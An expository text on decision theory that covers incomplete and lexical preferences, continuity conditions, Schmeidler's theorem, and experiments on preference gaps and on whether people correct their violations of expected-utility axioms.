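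If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, the policy never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it rules out X because she turned down something better, Z. Any option worse than X is also worse than Z, so the policy rules that out too and never makes her pass over X for something worse. It also never leaves her with nothing to choose, because if every later option were worse than Z, she would have foreseen this and kept Z.

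She has to apply the policy to whole plans. Suppose she becomes a lawyer and cannot rank an extra week's holiday against either €500 or €1,000. One year she refuses to give up €500 for the extra week, and the next year she gives up €1,000 for it. If she doesn't mind which year she has the holiday, she has paid €1,000 for something she could have had for €500. To avoid this, she has to remember the €500 offer she refused when she considers giving up €1,000.

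Gustafsson objects that options Nora has turned down are like sunk costs. By the time of the fourth offer, the orchestra at €40,000 is no longer available, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting €39,500. But Nora can refuse €39,500 even if accepting it wouldn't be irrational, because her preferences leave the choice open and she needs only some way of settling it. If she is certain that she will follow her policy, she gains nothing by paying €500 for protection. Gustafsson thinks she must be cautious even then, which is hard to accept.

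This makes the money pump for completeness weaker than the one for cyclic preferences. McClennen's resolute chooser may have to take an option she likes less at the moment of choice to avoid the cyclic pump, but Nora never does. This also weakens Gustafsson's other arguments that assume completeness, including the one about lumps of sugar and his argument for the Archimedean condition.

Someone might still say that Nora completes her preferences by following the policy. After swapping law for the orchestra, she keeps the orchestra when offered law at €59,500, just as she would if she preferred the orchestra. For any single series of offers that she foresees, some complete ranking would lead to the same result. We can put whatever she ends up with at the top, and this contradicts none of her preferences because she preferred nothing else on offer to it.

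But that ranking need not predict what she does elsewhere. If she had started with the orchestra and never had the chance of €60,000, she could have accepted law at €59,500. Her choice between the same two jobs depends on what she has turned down, so no utility function over the jobs accounts for both choices. The objection is stronger if she trades the same jobs for years. Each refusal rules out some later choices, so her behaviour looks increasingly as if she had a complete ranking. Which ranking it resembles depends on the order of the offers and on her arbitrary choices, so nobody could have used it to predict her behaviour at the start. Researchers disagree about whether capable artificial agents would have to complete their preferences, and some propose deliberately building agents with incomplete ones.

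### Several utility functions instead of one

Although no single utility function represents Nora's preferences, two together can. One gives more weight to income and the other to music.

| Job | Income function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Law at €60,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Law at €59,500 | 5 | 3 |
| Orchestra | 3 | 7 |

Nora counts one job as at least as good as another only if both functions rank it at least as high. Both rank law at €60,000 above law at €59,500, but one ranks the orchestra above both law jobs and the other ranks it below both. No job is therefore optimal, but law at €60,000 and the orchestra are both maximal. The instruction to optimise becomes an instruction to choose a maximal job, which here rules out only law at €59,500.

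A maximal option need not rank first under either function. Suppose Nora could also teach music, which scores 4 for income and 5 for music. Each function ranks one of the other jobs above teaching, but not the same one, so teaching is maximal. Now suppose she can toss a coin between law at €60,000 and the orchestra. The toss has an expected utility of 4.5 under the income function and 5.5 under the music function, so it beats teaching under both, and teaching is no longer maximal.

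Von Neumann and Morgenstern had conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equally desirable. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from their conditions. He showed that there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whichever of two lotteries the agent strictly prefers. Adding Nora's two scores gives such a function, with 10 for law at €60,000, 8 for law at €59,500, 10 for the orchestra and 9 for teaching. If she maximises it, she will never choose against her preferences. But it also ranks teaching above law at €59,500, although her two functions disagree about that pair. To represent which pairs she cannot rank, we need the whole set of functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, with a suitable continuity condition, preferences that satisfy the other conditions always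 have such a set.

Truman Bewley instead used one utility function and a set of probabilities. Suppose the orchestra is worth 10 to Nora if it keeps its public grant and 0 if it doesn't, while law is worth 6 either way. If she thinks the chance of keeping the grant is somewhere between 50% and 70%, the orchestra's expected utility is between 5 and 7. Law is better under some of these probabilities and the orchestra is better under others, so she has a gap, and raising the value of law to 6.2 does not close it. In Bewley's model she keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set. The cautious agent that chose the common pattern in Ellsberg's problem has no gap here, because it values the orchestra at its lowest expected utility, 5, and prefers law.

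We could also reverse Bewley's rule and call one option at least as good as another if at least one probability supports that ranking. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares the two rules. The reversed rule gains completeness but loses the transitivity of Bewley's rule. Under it, Nora is indifferent between the orchestra and law at either 6 or 6.2, yet she prefers law at 6.2 to law at 6. The same beliefs can therefore produce either a gap in her preferences or intransitive indifference, depending on how we define "at least as good".

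Whether we use a set of utilities or a set of probabilities, we need something more to predict which maximal option the agent will choose. In an example from *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026), agents cannot rank alternatives that are close together in an underlying order, and they choose the most salient maximal one. Some logics for reasoning about goals also leave options unranked.

### Looking for gaps in experiments

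In most experiments on choice, participants have to pick something, which hides any gaps in their preferences. For *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. Participants had a reason not to guess, because an algorithm estimated their preferences from their answers, ignoring any "don't know", and could then choose a gamble for them in a question they had never seen.

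About 39% of people answered "don't know" at least once, but such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. People seemed to distinguish "don't know" from indifference, because when the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

The same people also made all the comparisons without the option to say "the same" or "don't know". When they had earlier stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble 14% of the time. If we count every such reversal as a sign of a gap, 98% of participants had at least one, but this count is generous because one slip in dozens of comparisons is enough. The questions with the most reversals were also those to which other people most often answered "don't know" (a correlation of about 0.8). This suggests that difficult comparisons cause some of the reversals, although people could also reverse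 a choice because they were nearly indifferent.

Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, in 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% among the strict preferences people stated freely. Gaps and indifference probably explain much less than a third of the forced violations. Nielsen and Rigotti say they can explain about a third, because 29% of these violations involved a comparison that the participant had earlier marked "don't know" or "the same", but so did 22% of the cases without a violation.

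Gaps were almost as common when Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, with 37% reporting at least one. They conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, not how likely a verb was. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from a task in which people divided money between three assets. Their choices were about as consistent with maximising some utility function when two of the probabilities were unknown as when they knew all three. But participants had to choose, so anyone who had gaps and filled them consistently would have passed the test.

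### Paying to put off a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two he liked and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of hesitation experimentally in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. Participants chose from every possible menu of two to five headsets, and one in four later received a headset from a randomly selected menu. One group had to choose a headset each time. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if they won a headset from that menu.

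About 35% of the second group deferred at least once. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before making a final choice, so some may have been paying for information. In the second experiment, they learned nothing new, but deferral was about as common.

Of the people who could defer choosing a headset, 71% made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. However, people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have been fully consistent on the same menus, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that hesitation matters. Among people who had to choose, 47% of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70% of the least indecisive third. Among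 those who could defer, the figures were 78% and 72%.

Hesitation can also come from indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people could select as many pairs of gift cards from each menu as they liked. The choices of 100 people came close to maximising utility, and 83 of those people appeared indifferent between at least two pairs. But this analysis assumes completeness, so it would also classify some gaps in people's preferences as indifference.

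### Letting chance decide

A person who cannot rank two options might be happy to let chance decide. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, asked participants to choose between a bet on an urn of unknown composition and a lottery with known odds, or to let a random device choose for them. They repeated the choice with different odds. If someone's preferences are complete, and mixing two options with the same known lottery never changes which they prefer, they should want the device at most once, when the lottery and the bet are equally good to them. About half of the participants did not behave this way.

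These people might have enjoyed randomising, so a second experiment tested whether they would pay a small amount to do it. About half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The clearest evidence of incomplete preferences therefore comes from roughly a quarter of all participants.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a test that people with complete preferences should pass, even if they like randomising. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger, for 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wanted the money, so incomplete preferences could come only from imprecise beliefs. For each shape, students stated the odds at which they would take a lottery for the same prize, the odds at which they would keep the bet, and any range in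 between where they would choose by coin flip.

Suppose a student lets the coin decide between the lottery and a bet on a shape whenever the lottery's chance of winning is between 45% and 55%, and does this for both shapes. If her preferences are complete, she must find each coin toss at least as good as a 55% lottery. If she also likes randomising, or at least doesn't mind it, an equal mixture of the two tosses should be at least as good as the 55% lottery too. But half the time the mixture gives her that lottery, and otherwise it gives her an equal chance of betting on either shape, one of which must win. Her overall chance is half of 55% plus half of 50%, or 52.5%, so she would rank a 52.5% chance at least as high as a 55% chance of the same prize. If her preferences are incomplete, there is no contradiction, because choosing the coin shows only that she doesn't prefer the lottery.

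Students' answers fitted subjective expected utility in 53% of rounds. In 41% of rounds, they gave a range for at least one shape. In 43% of those, or about one in six of all rounds, their answers broke the limits that Halevy and colleagues derived from completeness, a mild form of transitivity and this attitude to mixtures. Bewley's model, with a coin toss for bets the student can't rank, predicts that the four ends of the two ranges average exactly 50%. The average was between 49% and 51% in about half of the rounds with a range. This is weak support for his model, because students who centred their ranges on 50% would produce the same result.

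Students were about equally good at spotting the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles with nearly the same areas, at 58% and 55%. But they gave a range in 54% of rounds with these rectangles and only 32% with the squares. We can compare squares by the length of one side, but for rectangles we have to combine two lengths. Careers and flats differ in many more respects, so gaps may be more common among them than among simple bets.

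## Checking continuity

Debreu's theorem and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem both require a condition that textbooks call continuity, but the conditions differ. Debreu's theorem requires a condition on small changes in the options themselves, such as a flat becoming slightly more expensive, while the Archimedean condition in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns small changes in the probabilities of fixed outcomes.

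An agent can satisfy either condition without the other. As we saw, Nora violates Debreu's condition if she cares only whether her commute is at most thirty minutes. But she still satisfies the Archimedean condition if she maximises expected utility.

Suppose Omar prefers higher yearly incomes to lower ones, so his preferences over guaranteed incomes are continuous. When he chooses between lotteries, he first minimises the chance of ending up with no income, and looks at the average income only to break ties. He prefers $50,001 to $50,000, and $50,000 to nothing. Yet he will never give up a guaranteed $50,000 for a lottery between $50,001 and nothing, however small the chance of nothing. His preferences over lotteries therefore violate the Archimedean condition, although they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

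Even for a single set of options, the exact version of continuity can matter. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, discuss an old example in which each option is a pair of numbers, x and y. Its utility is 2xy²/(x² + y⁴), or 0 if both numbers are 0. Along any straight line towards (0, 0), utility approaches 0. But on the curve x = y², utility is 1 everywhere except at (0, 0). An option with a utility of 1/2 is therefore better than (0, 0) but worse than some options arbitrarily close to (0, 0). Mixing two options only produces points on the straight line between them, so a test based on mixtures would miss the jump.

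Uyanik and Khan prove that seven versions of continuity are equivalent for complete and transitive preferences on suitably shaped sets if the preferences are convex, or if more of everything is never worse. Most textbook preferences over goods meet one of these conditions. The result applies to one set of options at a time, so we cannot use it to infer how Omar will treat lotteries from his preferences over incomes.

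### A dollar, a cent and death

Most people prefer a dollar to a cent and a cent to death. The Archimedean condition then requires them to prefer some lottery between the dollar and death to a sure cent. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) says that practically every decision theory textbook mentions an objection of this kind. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Normative vs. descriptive* (2010) quotes a lecturer named Solan, who presents the objection to students by giving death a utility of minus infinity. Gelman replies that he uses the same example to teach that dollars and lives can reasonably share a scale.

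Suppose someone would accept an extra one-in-a-million risk of death for $10 but no less. At the same rate, the 99-cent difference between a cent and a dollar is worth a risk of about one in ten million. If the lottery's chance of death is one in a hundred million, they should take it. People often accept risks like this, such as when they cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that such habits don't settle the matter. The Archimedean condition is a requirement of rationality only if it is unreasonable to refuse these risks. One argument that it is unreasonable is that small refusals add up. Someone who turns down the lottery a million times, at a risk of one in a trillion each time, gives up $990,000 to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a decision that is reasonable on its own may be unreasonable as a policy.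 A person who puts life above any amount of money doesn't need that reply, because she would also refuse $990,000 for a one-in-a-million risk, so her choices are consistent.

Larry Temkin's series of incomes poses a harder problem. It falls from over $1 million a year to nothing, one dollar at a time. At each step, it seems that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for some risk of losing one. But it also seems that no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that these judgements conflict, but he assumed expected utility in his proof, which already rules out the second judgement. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a better proof, assuming only that "equally good" is transitive and that replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves a lottery equally good. The second assumption follows from independence.

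Suppose an agent ranks five outcomes from A, the best, to E, a disaster. To the agent, B is as good as an even chance of A or C, C is as good as an even chance of B or D, and D is as good as an even chance of C or E. If we replace C and then D with their equivalent lotteries, B is as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of A, 1/4 of B, 1/8 of C and 1/8 of E. The agent must therefore find a risk of disaster acceptable even though the best prize, A, is only slightly better than B.

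Arrhenius and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by giving up the judgement about small steps. The series contains a border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes, and they think a person may refuse any risk of crossing it to gain one more dollar. If the border is vague, no particular step looks like the exception. Omar's border is precise and lies between one dollar and nothing. He would keep a certain income of $1 a year rather than take a 99.9999% chance of $2. This seems excessive, and moving the border higher would only mean treating some other dollar the same way.

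The condition can also fail in the opposite direction. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. If the patient prefers surgery however small its chance of success, no lottery that offers any chance of the long life is bad enough to refuse. Lehmann says we cannot dismiss this patient as irrational outright. That is easy to accept when the chance of success is one in ten, but harder at one in a trillion, when the patient gives up weeks of life for almost no chance of a longer one.

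### Lexical priority when risks differ slightly

Someone who refuses to risk death for a dollar still faces some risk of death, because people can die at home too. A person who gives survival lexical priority must therefore compare one risk of death with another.

| Route to work | Chance of death | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1.0000 in a million | Nothing |
| Tunnel | 1.0001 in a million | $1 million |

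She takes the bridge because its risk is lower by one in ten billion. Someone who wants $10 for each extra one-in-a-million risk would take the tunnel for a tenth of a cent.

Money affects her choice only when two options carry exactly the same risk, which hardly ever happens. Because the probability of survival can take any value between 0 and 1, her preferences over lotteries have no utility function, for the same reason that Nora's lexical ranking of flats had none. Rounding commutes to whole seconds solved the problem for Nora. Here the probability would need rounding, even though a person is either alive or dead.

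This is a problem for several moral views. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, mentions Kant's view that we must keep promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe's that we must never knowingly punish the innocent. He also cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who agrees with Parfit can either relieve poverty or support artists. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to art, but if only a guaranteed masterpiece does, the rule never applies, because nobody can guarantee one.

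A natural repair is to give a masterpiece priority only if its probability is above a threshold of, say, 10%. Huemer imagines two artists who each need $10,000. Suppose each would have a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Taken separately, each gift has a chance below the threshold, so the donor should give the money to the poor. But if the chances are independent, supporting both artists gives a 17% chance of at least one masterpiece, so the donor should support both.

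Thresholds for prohibitions have the same defect. Suppose a court may convict only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 1%. If that chance is 0.9% in each of a thousand independent cases, the court may convict every defendant, even though there is a 99.99% chance that at least one of them is innocent. Someone defending thresholds could apply the threshold to the court's whole policy, but then whether the court may convict one defendant would depend on how many others it tries, which has no bearing on that defendant's guilt.

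We could instead ignore small differences in risk. Suppose someone choosing between two jobs takes the better-paid one whenever the jobs' yearly risks of death differ by less than one in a million.

| Job | Yearly risk of death | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.0 in a million | $50,000 |
| Warehouse | 1.6 in a million | $51,000 |
| Driving | 2.2 in a million | $52,000 |

They prefer the warehouse over the office and driving over the warehouse, but the office over driving. Their preferences form a cycle, like those of Tversky's students, who ignored small differences in the chance of winning. Rounding every risk to the nearest one in a million would restore transitivity, but a tiny difference could still decide the choice if the two risks fell on either side of a rounding boundary.

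### What an agent can still maximise

Without the Archimedean condition, an agent may have no single utility to maximise. But Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that complete and transitive preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence can still be represented by several utilities, compared in order of priority. For example, each outcome could have one number for survival and another for money, with money mattering only when two lotteries tie on expected survival.

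| Option | Expected survival | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| A cent for certain | 1 | 0.01 |
| 99.9999% chance of a dollar, otherwise death | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |

The agent compares the first numbers and takes the cent. The second numbers would matter only if the first were equal. The agent still optimises, in the sense that it chooses an option at least as good as every other, but we can't summarise its preferences with one continuous utility function. Aryal shows that the only continuous functions available for a lexical ranking are multiples of each other, so they reflect only the top consideration.

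*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses this kind of model for severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. It responds to Steel's 2015 account of the precautionary principle. Steel appeared to think a quantitative version was impossible.

Another approach is to keep a single utility but allow infinite values. Ordinary infinity doesn't work, because if death has a utility of minus infinity, then so does every lottery with any chance of death, and the agent is indifferent between a 1% risk and a 99% risk. But some number systems include infinitely large numbers that obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Let H be such a number, and give death a utility of 0, a cent H + 0.01 and a dollar H + 1. If the chance of death is q, the lottery between the dollar and death is worth (1 − q)(H + 1). This is less than the cent's utility by qH + q − 0.99, which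 is infinite for any ordinary q above zero. A 1% risk of death is still better than a 99% risk.

Lehmann uses such numbers differently, treating two utilities as equal if their difference is infinitely small compared with their size. Suppose one lottery offers a chance of a holiday in Hawaii, and another offers the same chance plus a magazine if you lose. If the holiday is infinitely better than the magazine, his agent is indifferent between the lotteries. This violates independence, which Hausner's approach preserves.

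Lehmann's model fits the patient who would have surgery at any chance of success, since a long life can have an infinite utility while the other two outcomes have finite ones. It does not fit someone who wants a dollar but won't risk death for it, at least with the positive utilities Lehmann concentrates on. If survival has an infinite utility, the extra 99 cents are infinitely small by comparison, so in the model the agent does not prefer the dollar to the cent.

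Infinite utilities can still be bounded. Robert Aumann argued against unbounded utilities because, with them, some prize would be so good that the agent would trade a long and happy life for a gamble offering a tiny chance of the prize and death otherwise. Lehmann points out that a long and happy life can itself have infinite utility and be the best possible outcome, in which case no such prize exists.

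### Why choices alone cannot refute continuity

Suppose we offer Omar lotteries in which the chance of losing his income is one in a million, then one in a billion, then one in a trillion, and he refuses them all. He has not violated the Archimedean condition, which requires only that he accept some chance, because we could always offer a smaller one. Debreu's condition also concerns "sufficiently small" changes, so choices like these cannot refute it either, as Afriat's theorem confirms for purchases. Omar could tell us that he would refuse every such lottery, but then our evidence would be what he says about his reasons rather than what he chooses.

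This is why economists often call continuity a technical condition. Peter Wakker, whom Khan and Uyanık quote, accepts that such conditions have no empirical meaning by themselves, but warns that they can gain it when combined with others. In Khan and Uyanık's example, the options are all the numbers from 0 upwards, and someone chooses 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2. If this person is never indifferent between different numbers, their preferences cannot be continuous.

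To see why, we can compare 0 with the numbers from 1 to 2. None of them is as good as 0, so among these numbers, those at least as good as 0 are the same as those better than 0. Continuity makes the first set closed and the second open, so the second includes every number close enough to one of its members. A set that is both closed and open on an unbroken stretch of numbers must contain the whole stretch or none of it. But this set contains 1 and not 2. *On an Extension of a Theorem of Eilenberg* (2019) uses a similar argument to show that continuous preferences on a connected set are transitive if they never allow indifference between different options.

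A strong continuity condition can also make up for a weaker independence condition. *Expected utility, independence, and continuity* (Ozbek, 2023) proves a version of the expected utility theorem that applies independence only to 50–50 mixtures but requires a strong continuity condition. Someone who doubts independence should therefore check the continuity condition as well.

### How continuity can force completeness

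Schmeidler's 1971 theorem makes the strongest case against treating continuity as a technicality. Its assumptions are:

- The set of options is connected, so we cannot split it into two separate open pieces.
- Every option is at least as good as itself, and preferences are transitive.
- The agent strictly prefers at least one option to another.
- For every option X, the options at least as good as X form a closed set, and so do the options that X is at least as good as.
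- For every option X, the options strictly better than X form an open set, and so do the options strictly worse than X.

The theorem's conclusion is that the agent's preferences are complete. The proof uses the fact that, in a connected space of options, any set that is both open and closed contains either every option or none. Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y.

1. Take all the options better than Y, together with all those worse than X. This set is open. Adding the options exactly as good as X or Y changes nothing, because those as good as X are already better than Y, and those as good as Y are already worse than X. The set is therefore closed too, so it contains every option.
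2. Now suppose there is a preferential gap between V and W. By the first step, V is better than Y or worse than X. If V is better than Y, we can repeat the first step with V in place of X, which shows that W is better than Y or worse than V. Because of the gap, W is not worse than V, so it must be better than Y.
3. The options worse than both V and W therefore include Y. They form an open set. They also form a closed set, because an option that V and W are both at least as good as cannot be exactly as good as V. If it were, W would be at least as good as V, and there would be no gap. The same holds with V and W exchanged. The set therefore contains every option, including V, which would have to be worse than itself.

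If V is instead worse than X, the same argument works with the options better than both V and W, so the gap is impossible in either case.

Schmeidler remarked that topological conditions, unlike transitivity or completeness, have no intuitive meaning for behaviour, and that researchers assume them only to use the mathematics. Yet here they rule out every gap. Khan and Uyanık also prove the converse, that a set must be connected if all preferences of this kind on it are complete. A set of only three flats is not connected, so the theorem does not rule out a gap in Nora's preferences between two of them.

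Someone who wants to allow gaps on a connected set can keep transitivity and the closed-set condition but give up the open-set condition. Gorno and Rivello (2020) study such preferences in *Connected Incomplete Preferences*. In one of their examples, a lottery over sums of money ranks above another only if, for every sum, it gives at least as good a chance of winning at least that much. This rule leaves a gap between a certain $50 and a coin toss for $100, because the toss gives a better chance of winning $100 but a worse chance of winning at least $50.

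The rule ranks a certain $50 strictly above a certain $49. But if we add even a one-in-a-trillion chance of $100 to the $49, the rule no longer ranks the two options, because only the second offers any chance of $100. This violates the open-set condition, as Nora did when she ranked flats only if one was no worse on both rent and commute. It does not look irrational, because the agent has only stopped ranking two options once each has an advantage the other lacks, and has not reversed its preference. The open-set condition therefore needs its own defence, beyond mathematical convenience.

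## Asking people whether their violations are mistakes

Many people violate transitivity or independence in experiments, so neither condition describes everyone's choices. Either could still be a norm if the people who violate it would rather follow it. If most people would correct their Allais choices, as Savage corrected his, an adviser who recommends expected utility can appeal to standards her clients already hold. She needs another defence of independence if they understand their violations and keep them.

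Allais thought that a rational person could stand by these violations. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was arguing about "the rational man" and not "the real man", although later economists mostly used his problem as evidence about how people behave.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like Allais's, presented arguments about the answers, and let them choose again. Violations of independence remained common even after people had read the argument for independence. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small to settle much.

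### Handing the choice to a rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a larger experiment with real payments. They call a violation a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and what it implies for their choices. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages.

In the first stage, participants saw rules drawn as diagrams, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they could let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A instead of choosing between A and C. Six of the rules were axioms, and another six were "control axioms" that reversed them, so someone who accepted the reverse of transitivity and made the same choices would get C. The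 control axioms showed how often people would accept any rule an experimenter offered.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or do neither.

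People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed rules about 10% of the time. Accepting an axiom did not help them follow it, since they broke the axioms they had accepted in 30% of tests and the ones they had declined in 24%. When they saw conflicts between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. With the reversed rules, they dropped the rule more often (35%) than they changed their choices to fit it (20%).

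Participants left 37% of their conflicts with the axioms unresolved, though some participants may have been tired. In a variant where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

The averages hide large differences between the axioms.

| Axiom | Accepted it | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
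|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people made changes that left a conflict, or changed their lottery choices and also dropped the axiom. Consistency here means making the same choice when the same pair appears again. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (property alpha) means that removing a lottery someone passed over should not change their choice. Branch independence is the part of independence that the Allais pattern violates, and stochastic dominance is the principle that better chances of more money are preferable.

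### Which axioms people correct

A person who changes her lottery choices to fit a rule may care about that rule, or may just be willing to follow rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, therefore reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They calculated the share of violations of each axiom that each person corrected, and compared it with the share for the reversed axiom. People corrected violations of the axiom significantly more often than violations of its reverse only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The lack of a significant difference for consistency means little, because only 5% of participants had accepted the reversed rule, which left hardly anything to compare.

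Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% accepted the axiom, but 51% accepted its reverse. People who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reverse. So the preference for the axiom is real, but even people who had said they wanted to follow it left most of their violations uncorrected.

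The two axioms that passed are among those needed for an ordinary utility function, and neither is specific to expected utility. But Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity tests, one lottery was plainly better than the others, so anyone who produced a cycle had probably not been paying attention. People who correct such a slip might still keep a cycle they had a reason for.

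The evidence that people want to follow independence is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. When people had accepted a rule and broken it, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its reverse. Participants with above-average scores on a set of reasoning puzzles didn't favour independence either, as they dropped it about as often as they changed their choices to fit it (30% against 27%). Those with below-average scores changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence.

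In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 paid participants. Those who had broken independence read Savage's argument for it, and those who had respected it read Allais's argument for breaking it. After reading, 32 people switched to respecting independence and 33 switched to breaking it, so the share who broke it stayed at about 41%. Before reading, violators were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its opposite, in which someone gambles when a safe prize is available but plays safe when it isn't. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the opposite. Most of the people who had first shown the opposite pattern gave it up, though nobody had offered an argument for it.

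This suggests that some violations of independence are mistakes and others are not. It also shows how much a result can depend on which arguments people hear. If everyone had read only Savage's argument, independence would have looked more popular than it was.

### Violations that people keep

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. They kept the three stages but left out the reversed rules, because these could have made the axioms look sensible by contrast. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They also let everyone revise, including people who had declined an axiom or never broken it, and showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together.

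People choosing between these lotteries might break the axioms to avoid regret. In the main version, participants could see what each lottery would pay in the same event. One set of three lotteries, adapted from a 1991 experiment, tested transitivity.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third | €9 | €9 | €9 |

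Someone might choose the second lottery over the first because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose the third over the second to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9. But she might choose the first over the third, because getting €9 when she could have had €24 would be worse still. In the original experiment, with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 people chose in this cycle.

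A person can produce this cycle by following a definite rule. Suppose her utility for money is its square root, her regret is the cube of the utility she has missed, and she always picks the lottery with the lower average regret. Her average regret is 0.66 if she picks the second lottery over the first, and 1.02 for the reverse. It is 0.29 if she picks the third over the second, and 0.61 for the reverse. It is 0.27 if she picks the first over the third, and 2.74 for the reverse. Her choices therefore form a cycle even though she applies her rule correctly.

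Herweg and colleagues tested transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence and a stronger kind of consistency, requiring people to treat two lotteries alike if they give the same chances of the same prizes. They counted a violation as a mistake if, in the end, the person accepted the axiom and changed their lotteries to fit it, and as intentional if the person declined the axiom and still broke it.

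Pairing each of the 237 participants with each of the four axioms gives 948 cases. In 59% the person never broke the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour was hard to interpret. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes. Stochastic dominance was the exception, with about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

About 55% of participants could not be classified individually, for instance because they corrected one violation and kept another. Of the rest, 24% never broke an axiom (about 11% of all participants), 24% made only mistakes (about 11%), and 52% intentionally broke at least one axiom (about 23%).

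### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different people's violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted the axiom in the first stage, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share of violations fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity, from 91% to 63% for branch independence and from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance.

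The two teams also differed in how they classified people who broke an axiom and then changed nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded an unresolved conflict if the person had accepted the axiom, while Herweg and colleagues recorded an intentional violation if the person had declined it. About 71% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues classified as intentional came from people who had declined the axiom at the start. These people had seen which choices the axiom implied, so keeping their own is some evidence that they meant them. But a person can decline an assistant because she likes making her own choices or expects to follow the axiom without help, and she may then be too tired to reconsider.

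Acceptance was also lower in the second experiment. It averaged 61% across the axioms, with 68% for transitivity and only 40% for branch independence. The missing reversed rules may explain part of the drop, but so may the new wording and the more detailed diagrams. Herweg and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their experiment cannot separate the effects.

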